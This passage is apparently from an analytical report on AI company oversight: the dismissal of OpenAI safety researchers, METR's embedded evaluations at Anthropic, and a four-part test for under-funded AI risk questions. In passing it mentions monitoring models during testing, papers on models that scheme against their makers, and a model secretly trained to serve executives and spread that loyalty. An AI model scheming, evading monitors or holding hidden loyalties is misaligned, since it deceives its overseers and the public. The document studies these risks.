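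The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

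Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Wang had received access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that senior staff supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking to the press.

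OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. An employer may have legal reasons for keeping them private, but without them the public cannot check its account.

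OpenAI said its policies were clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. They also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. If the policies were unsettled, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still told METR something that his managers considered confidential. If Wang's account is right, her case had little to do with outside evaluators. The claim that OpenAI punished contact with METR therefore depends mainly on Korbak's recollection of a conversation.

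In late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks but also as an ordinary precaution, and the missing messages might have settled the dispute.

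Citing The New York Times, the members of Congress also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If accurate, this is an unusually direct account of a commercial deadline limiting what a company learned about its own models. OpenAI later replayed the breach with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring was feasible, although OpenAI designed the new monitors with hindsight.

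The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR or restrict its access. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it made METR one of its embedded assessors. The researchers also feared that their former colleagues would stop raising concerns, which is much harder to check because there would be nothing to observe.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who can edit them

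An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI company's models or checks its safety claims. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

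*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

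In mid-November, OpenAI announced its terms for METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They too publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Agreeing the scope gives OpenAI a say in the questions as well as the text, which could produce an agenda effect that no reader of the finished report would notice. Delays matter because a company may have replaced a model by the time an assessment of it appears. However, four groups with different specialities may notice problems that one would miss.

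Evaluators also differ on whether to take company money. METR refuses it, but used free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) for its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Epoch AI takes company contracts, subject to its check on editorial control.

OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of the o3 model in December 2024, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. OpenAI could also see many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to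 tell contributors. Epoch's rule about editorial control would not have prevented the nondisclosure, because the contract restricted what Epoch could say about its funder, not the content of the test.

Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

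His point about authority is strong. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. His point about friendships is harder to judge, because they could make METR's staff reluctant to criticise Anthropic or make Anthropic's staff more candid with METR. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published the assessments that would test his prediction.

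### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

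Bot Mutiny summarises the published measurements, which leave a lot of room for doubt. The measurements are based mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
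| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR still settled on a figure near two, but readers cannot see most of the rest of its evidence. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe.

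Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable for anyone who fears a race to build powerful AI, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would give the same reason and make the same redactions. Anthropic is less likely to have been hiding bad news, because METR was free to publish its headline conclusion. The company was also about to sell shares, and a finding of rapid progress could have attracted investors as well as alarmed regulators.

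Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories for redaction it announced in October. The work began in August, before that announcement, so later reports under the narrower terms may contain more. But a company's methods for speeding up research are closely tied to the design of its models, which is still one of the categories Anthropic can redact.

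METR's access did show how much a company's public account can differ from its private one. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

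Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out the doubt. Hidden doubt is one sign Rovner looks for when he suspects that an estimate has been politicized. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that simply approved whatever its host wrote would not have reached these conclusions, so they count against Gyges's view, though they don't answer his point about authority.

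Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a behavioural test because its training taught it to pass that kind of test. In her view, researchers can't develop proper standards if the public has to rely on judgements it can't inspect.

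The redacted evidence supports her argument. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other researchers could have tried to settle it.

### What researchers told interviewers

Most researchers who study AI's risks never quarrel publicly with a company, but interviews can reach some of them. For *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, researchers at two Canadian universities surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They wanted to know why the field rarely does research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users.

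The researchers recruited mainly from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and added people through social media and by searching for people who had written prominent papers. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities. The interviewees were 14 academics, two people at non-profits and one industry researcher, so the study mostly records what outsiders think of companies.

Several interviewees distrusted industry research. A manager at a non-profit said that much of the evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and that people accept it because they assume the companies have the best scientists. The industry researcher also worried about commercial organisations' influence on the field. Others valued companies' talent and their data on how people use AI, and one thought companies doing risky studies should follow academic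 standards more closely. These comments are evidence of the companies' reputation more than of their conduct, because none describes a study that a company prevented.

The interviewees had more direct knowledge of what had stopped their own work. Survey respondents rated obstacles from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. After losing a major grant, one researcher dropped a fully planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. A funder could pay for 300 such papers with the money for that one study, and so could end up neglecting research on users without being opposed to it.

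Supervisors also influenced what got studied. One doctoral student's adviser cared only about better test scores and achieving AGI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects that mattered to them while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student feared that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research. Technical researchers also valued studies of people less than social researchers did. A new funder might change the field more slowly than the size of its grants suggests, because students would still need a supervisor to approve the work.

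The study acknowledges that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic to human research. Its authors all do such research themselves. Sceptics might have complained, as even some interviewees did, that such research is often too poorly designed to be worth the money.

### Findings that embarrass the companies

AI companies have recently published some research that does not help them. *Studying People to Study AI* observes that the leading companies concentrated until very recently on what models can do rather than on how people use them, and cites two exceptions. In one, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely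 people may simply have used it more. Even so, plaintiffs and regulators could quote the result against OpenAI, which helped produce and publish it.

The other exception is an experiment that Anthropic published in early 2026, in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Anthropic sells coding assistants to employers, who might reasonably worry about this result.

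These two studies are better evidence against simple capture than the companies' many papers on deceptive models. A paper about a model that schemes against its makers is awkward, but it also makes the product sound powerful. A finding that a chatbot may make people lonely doesn't help sell it. Still, two studies can't show how many similar ones the companies considered and rejected. The economists' complaints about OpenAI also came after its study of loneliness, and a company can tolerate research on one unwelcome subject while avoiding another.

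Staff also say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Cotra notes that by September 2026 both companies had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

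Such statements show that employees can discuss catastrophic risk openly, at least in general terms. They are weaker evidence that employees can publish research on harm from products already on sale. A study of how last year's chatbot affected its users might reveal internal data and give someone grounds to sue, while an opinion about the future does neither. Kokotajlo and the economists who left OpenAI complained about limits on publishing research, which a company may impose even if it lets staff sign petitions.

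## Which AI risk questions lack a paying audience

Questions that nobody ever proposed to study are hard to spot because there is no one to complain, as an employee can when a company blocks a study. To find them, researchers have to start with a list of candidates and ask whether a lack of willing funders best explains each gap.

### A test in four parts

A question is under-demanded if it meets four conditions:

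1. Someone would decide differently if they knew the answer.
2. No present funder gains enough from a public answer to pay for one.
3. Researchers could study it with methods and data they can get.
4. Little work exists, given how much is at stake.

A lack of funding for a question does no harm if nobody would act on the answer. If the data or methods needed to answer it don't exist, the problem is difficulty rather than neglect, and money alone won't help much. A question that already has funders is no longer neglected, even if the work on it is still young.

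Whether a funder would pay is the hardest of these to check, because funders rarely publish their refusals. A single grant doesn't settle it, since it may cover only a small part of the subject, but a programme that invites new applicants almost does. What counts as "little" work also depends on how high the stakes are, and people who worry about different risks will disagree about that.

### Asking the experts

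Expert surveys may miss neglected questions because most of the experts work on questions that somebody already funds. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. For each area they knew, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5: that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Areas were ranked by the product of their two average ratings.

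Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the score would have been about 18.4 and the area would have ranked sixth. Tests for deception and for help with biological or chemical weapons also ranked near the top, as did monitoring of AI agents. Three areas on interactions between AI systems made the top 11, which fits the gap that Delaney and colleagues, at the same institute, had found in company research.

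The survey deliberately left out governance and effects on society, so it can't be used to rank most of the candidates below. Its threshold for severe harm would also fit a cyberattack better than widespread loneliness.

Several of the favoured areas already had philanthropic money. O'Brien and colleagues mention Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn as funders of Epoch AI's forecasting, and Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as funders of Redwood Research. The funders may have chosen well, but the survey's participants were mainly people who had written papers in each area, and an unfunded subject would have had few such people to invite. Responses were anonymous, so nobody can check how many people rated their own field. The researchers still judged tests of dangerous capabilities to be underfunded, and five of the 31 respondents who favoured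 such work said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the security company Irregular, ranks problems in AI security and finds that many of the most important are also among the hardest to tackle. This supports the idea that some gaps exist because the problems are hard, though Irregular sells security expertise and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

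Lists of wanted projects have a different weakness, because questions with little demand are more likely to be missing from them. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* includes technical work on how governments could enforce limits on computing power, and *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one grantmaker's plan to fund work that might delay or avert a superintelligence with goals of its own. A project on a grantmaker's list may lack researchers, but it has at least one willing funder.

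### Broken safety commitments

Laws in California, New York and the European Union rely heavily on safety plans that AI companies write themselves, so regulators would have good reason to change their approach if they knew how often the companies broke their safety promises. The companies have little reason to pay for a public count.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, who work at three American universities, made the most systematic attempt so far to check whether companies kept their promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13%.

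A company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence that it had complied, so the missing 47% is not a rate of broken promises. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but some silence is prudent here because publishing details could help thieves. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, which caps the average at about 21%. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on labelling them.

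The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for violations directly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes four of its cases:

- OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026 without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. It said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.
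- Google released a much stronger version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode and pointed to tests of an older model. It later said it had run extra tests.
- xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to a coding model.
- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

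A sceptic might count four broken promises here, while someone who accepted every company's explanation would count none, since Anthropic changed its rule openly. The OpenAI case could have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 penalises companies that don't follow their published plans. The Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

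Some funding exists for this kind of checking. The Future of Life Institute publishes a regular scorecard, and Coefficient Giving has one on its wish list. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information. Four companies didn't answer the institute's questions. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

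The main obstacles are therefore vague promises and closed records, which make this question difficult but not impossible to answer. The companies are partly to blame, because they wrote the promises and keep the records. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders can't check that without the company's internal test results.

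### Power in few hands

Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers willing to take part, and dictators have depended on police, officials and taxpayers. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would weaken this check on power. *AI-enabled coups* describes how a head of state might press for military systems that put his commands first, despite legal limits. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that a company could secretly train a model to serve its executives, and that the model might pass this loyalty to the models it helped build. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to look after its citizens.

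In a Delphi survey described by MIT Sloan, experts placed concentrated power among the five AI risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. Yet 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice from an effective altruist perspective, knew of only "a few dozen people" working on AI-driven concentration of power. An AI company would be unlikely to pay for a public study of whether its executives could seize control of a country. A few years ago, power concentration would have looked like a clear example of an under-demanded question.

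Philanthropists have since funded work on AI-driven power concentration. The Future of Life Institute's programme *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* opened in 2024, offered up to $4 million and supported 13 projects. One tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another forecasts how a group might lock in its power for a long time. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million to pay for an expanded research group until June 2027, with endorsements from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered support, including money, even to people without a concrete project idea.

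The sums are small. Forethought's whole request was less than 0.5% of what Coefficient was expected to give in 2026. But a shortage of funders no longer explains why so few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours suggests one reason is that badly executed plans could backfire, so it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Peter Favaloro, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, has mentioned another reason in technical safety, which is that the foundation found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

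Research on AI and market power seems to be short of money rather than interested researchers. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* reports 201 applicants for eight grants of up to $70,000, or about 25 per grant, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

The research on coups also came from people the funders already knew. Tom Davidson, its lead author, had worked at Open Philanthropy and Britain's AI Security Institute. He now works at Forethought and sits on Epoch AI's board. His background may have helped him get a hearing for an unusual idea sooner than someone without those contacts. The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities, so a scholar who thought AI was overrated but still dangerous in a dictator's hands would have struggled to win a grant from it.

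### Misuse by the government that pays

Governments are unlikely to commission public studies of how they themselves might abuse AI, but other funders can. The Future of Life Institute's 13 projects include one reviewing laws and programmes connected with mass surveillance and another building an index of AI's role in authoritarian rule. Humanity AI, a pooled fund created by ten American foundations, gave $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute, partly for work on AI's effects on government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil liberties.

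The Future of Life Institute also supported a survey of national security experts, which the Institute for Security and Technology published as *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 111 respondents worried that the U.S. government relied so heavily on the AI industry's expertise that companies could capture their regulators.

In the United States, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of money to research on government surveillance. Researchers can study surveillance laws, but not a classified system that selects people to watch. In countries where the government can shut down a foundation or block grants from abroad, there may be nobody both willing and able to pay for this research.

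### Slowing or pausing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. IFP, a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow down automated AI research through international agreement. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that by September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace. Governments deciding how to respond would need to know whether a slowdown could work and what its downsides would be.

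Research on whether a pause could work has grown quickly. Lawfare points out that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish little because its rivals would carry on. Most proposals therefore involve an agreement between countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that such a deal must limit computing power and research on better algorithms, because progress in one can make up for limits on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium is in a country's interest if it considers losing control of AI bad enough compared with the benefits of winning.

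*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause agreement between two countries might last. The leading country starts six months ahead, and both countries stop advancing. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding computer chips, so a secret project could run faster every month, and by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. As the catch-up time shrinks, the agreement needs closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost becomes too high for the two countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

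By Gan's figures, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China, calls for a five-year pause. Gan's figures are illustrative assumptions, so they don't show that Plan A would fail, but they are a reason to measure the cost of monitoring.

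In the model used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the effect of a 12-month pause depends on when it starts. The pause adds risk while the existing AI stays in use, but it reduces risk later because computing power keeps growing during the pause and lets the laboratory catch up faster afterwards. A pause at the start of the period studied adds 0.028 to the total hazard and removes 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 adds more risk than it removes, because the AI in use by then is more dangerous. The case for an early pause assumes that the danger of rapid progress rises only in proportion to its speed. If it rose more steeply, catching up quickly could add risk.

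The feasibility of a pause is no longer a neglected question. Gan, a university economist, names no funder in his acknowledgements. He may have studied pauses simply because they interested him, which is possible when the work needs little more than a computer. Parrack's analysis came from Forethought, which has philanthropic support. Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is a lead of several years in computing power. Its lead in research is only a few months.

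The benefits that people would lose during a pause are much less studied. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) wrote in September that he had seen no great analysis of them. He suggested asking how much slower the economy would grow over one year, or five, if companies stopped training stronger models but people could still adapt existing ones, build better tools around them and reorganise their businesses. The cost of a pause is only the growth that these improvements couldn't replace. A blog post, *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), tries to forecast the effects on investors, assuming that regulation would slow AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed.

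Plenty of people would pay for an estimate of what an AI pause would cost if the answer suited them, but few of them would gain from a study that might come out either way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, so investors would welcome a study showing that a pause would be ruinous. Donors who favour a pause would prefer a low figure. Large AI companies may not all want the same answer, since critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, fear that a slowdown would protect them from smaller rivals.

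There is therefore too little demand for a neutral estimate of the effects of pausing AI development, at least for now. Interest in a pause has risen only recently, so a finance ministry may still commission one. Funders on opposing sides could also pay for one jointly, as carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency do with the Health Effects Institute's research.

### A crash in AI shares

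Banks and investors pay generously for research on whether AI shares will crash, but most writing on how a crash would affect safety work is commentary.

*AI stocks could crash*, written in 2024 or earlier, warned that safety organisations could lose income in a crash because some of their main donors held shares in technology companies. Other assets would probably fall at the same time, and donors might lose half their capital. The exposure has grown since then because Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged much of their stock.

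Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that many AI policy experts earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others expected, so they could lose influence if politicians decided that AI had been a bubble, even if the technology kept improving. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that AI companies short of customers might turn to military contracts. A crash could also make strict regulation easier to pass, because the companies would have less money and political influence to resist it.

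The financial part would cost little to study. Suppose a charity gets 80% of its income from donors who hold half their wealth in AI shares. If those shares fell by 60% and the donors' other assets by 20%, the donors would lose 40% of their wealth. If they cut their giving in proportion, the charity would lose 32% of its income. Repeating this calculation for every large grantee would show which kinds of research are most at risk. The collapse of FTX in 2022 is a real case for comparison.

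Charities could use the answer to decide how much to keep in reserve, and donors could use it to decide when to sell. But a donor can work out the answer privately, and publishing it might embarrass the donor or worry grantees. Like the company in the worked example, the donor gets most of the benefit without telling anyone. As a result, there is too little demand for a public answer, though the private analysis may already exist.

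### Lost income

Research on job losses from AI has a paying audience, even though AI companies sell automation and might not want to publicize the job losses it causes. Former OpenAI economists have complained about this reluctance. But Anthropic has committed $200 million to the subject, the LEAP panel forecasts AI's effects on work, and Humanity AI pays for research on workers' rights.

Some of the most relevant findings predate this money. *经济学家研究指出过度自动化导致效率失灵，Anthropic引证主张放缓AI研发* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises a 2022 paper by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi. They argue that workers lose income as soon as automation displaces them, while the gains arrive only after those workers have retrained and found new jobs. Workers who can't borrow must cut their spending until then, and companies don't take this into account when they decide how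 fast to automate. In the main version of their model, automation gets halfway to its final level in about 20 years if governments do nothing. The best policy would stretch this to about 47 years, for a gain worth roughly 4% of consumption, even without counting the benefits of greater equality. The gain is much smaller if workers can change jobs easily.

Anthropic has cited the paper in support of slowing AI. That later citation could not have influenced a result from 2022, but the choice to cite it resembles the selective sharing that Weatherall and colleagues modelled. Although employers still hold much of the data showing which workers AI has replaced, the subject as a whole is no longer neglected.

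### Slow harm to users

Several databases collect reports of harm from AI. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a project that sorts such reports by type and severity. These databases are useful for events with a date, such as a fraud or a crash. But if a teenager gradually stops seeing friends over a year of talking to a chatbot, there may never be an incident to report.

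The study of loneliness among ChatGPT users that OpenAI helped to produce is among the best so far, but it lasted only four weeks and couldn't establish whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier or lonely people use it more. Researchers could get closer to an answer by paying a random half of a group of regular users to stop for six months and comparing them with the rest. They wouldn't need OpenAI's records, although those would help. Parents, schools and regulators could all act on the result.

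Of the nine questions, the one that requires long, independent studies of users is probably the clearest case of too little demand. This is partly because such studies are expensive, but motive matters too. AI companies could lose sales and lawsuits if the harm turned out to be real. Lawyers suing them would pay mainly for evidence that helped their clients. The OpenAI Foundation could include such a study in its work on young people, despite its stake in OpenAI, and its grants will show how willing a funder with such a stake is to support this research.

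### Countries without a large funder

A safety test costs about the same whether the language it covers has five million speakers or 500 million, but an AI company can protect more revenue by testing a language with more paying users. The company therefore has less reason to check how its chatbot handles a medical question in a language with few paying users, and a poor country's government may not be able to pay for the check instead. Most of the large philanthropic funders of AI safety are American, and their staff are more likely to notice problems close to home.

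This argument is mainly theoretical, and some money does cross borders. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists around the world report on AI, and the Future of Life Institute accepted applications from every country for its grants on power, although only in English. In the 1970s Canada's development research agency paid for an Argentine model of the world economy, so a foreign funder can support questions its own citizens weren't asking. There is probably too little demand for research on harm in these countries, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for harm to users.

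### Whether safety money speeds up AI

Training models with human feedback made chatbots less offensive, and also made them useful enough to sell. If other safety research has similar side effects, donors who fund it may be hastening the danger they want to prevent.

What a funder or regulator should do depends on how much safety research also makes AI more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. In this model, fixing the share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work does little harm unless safety work also makes AI more capable. In the survey of research priorities, a respondent similarly warned that better forecasting of new abilities, the area ranked highest, could help developers improve their models and so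 cancel out some of the safety benefit.

If a study found that safety research improves AI companies' products, the result would embarrass safety funders and the researchers they support. AI companies have no obvious reason to pay for such a study either, since they benefit if outsiders improve their products for free. Critics of the AI safety movement might welcome the result, but their sponsorship would make others doubt it.

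Researchers could sample grant-funded papers and count how many of their methods later appeared in commercial models. It would be harder to estimate how soon the companies would have invented those methods themselves. Funders show too little demand for this research, but even a well-funded study might be inconclusive.

### The verdicts

For each gap, the table gives the main explanation other than a lack of willing funders. Pausing has two rows because its feasibility and its cost have received such different amounts of work.

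| Question | Who has paid for related work | Main rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often companies break safety commitments | Future of Life Institute | Vague promises, closed records | Merely difficult |
| Misuse of AI by the government that pays | American foundations | Official secrecy | Merely difficult in the United States; possibly under-demanded elsewhere |
| Seizure or concentration of power | Future of Life Institute; donors to Forethought | Few ready projects, fear of backfiring | No longer neglected |
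| Whether a pause could work | Donors to Forethought; some work has no named sponsor | Untested assumptions about monitoring | No longer neglected |
| What a pause would cost | Nobody on a large scale | Serious interest is recent | Under-demanded, perhaps briefly |
| Effect of a crash in AI shares on safety work | Mostly unfunded commentary | Donors may have private answers | Under-demanded |
| Who loses income to automation | Anthropic, foundations | Employers hold the data | No longer neglected |
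| Slow harm to users | OpenAI, for a four-week study | High cost, closed data | Under-demanded |
| Harm in countries with no large funder | A few international grants | Too few local researchers | Probably under-demanded, on thin evidence |
| Whether safety funding speeds up AI | No dedicated funder | Hard to know what companies would have done anyway | Under-demanded and difficult |
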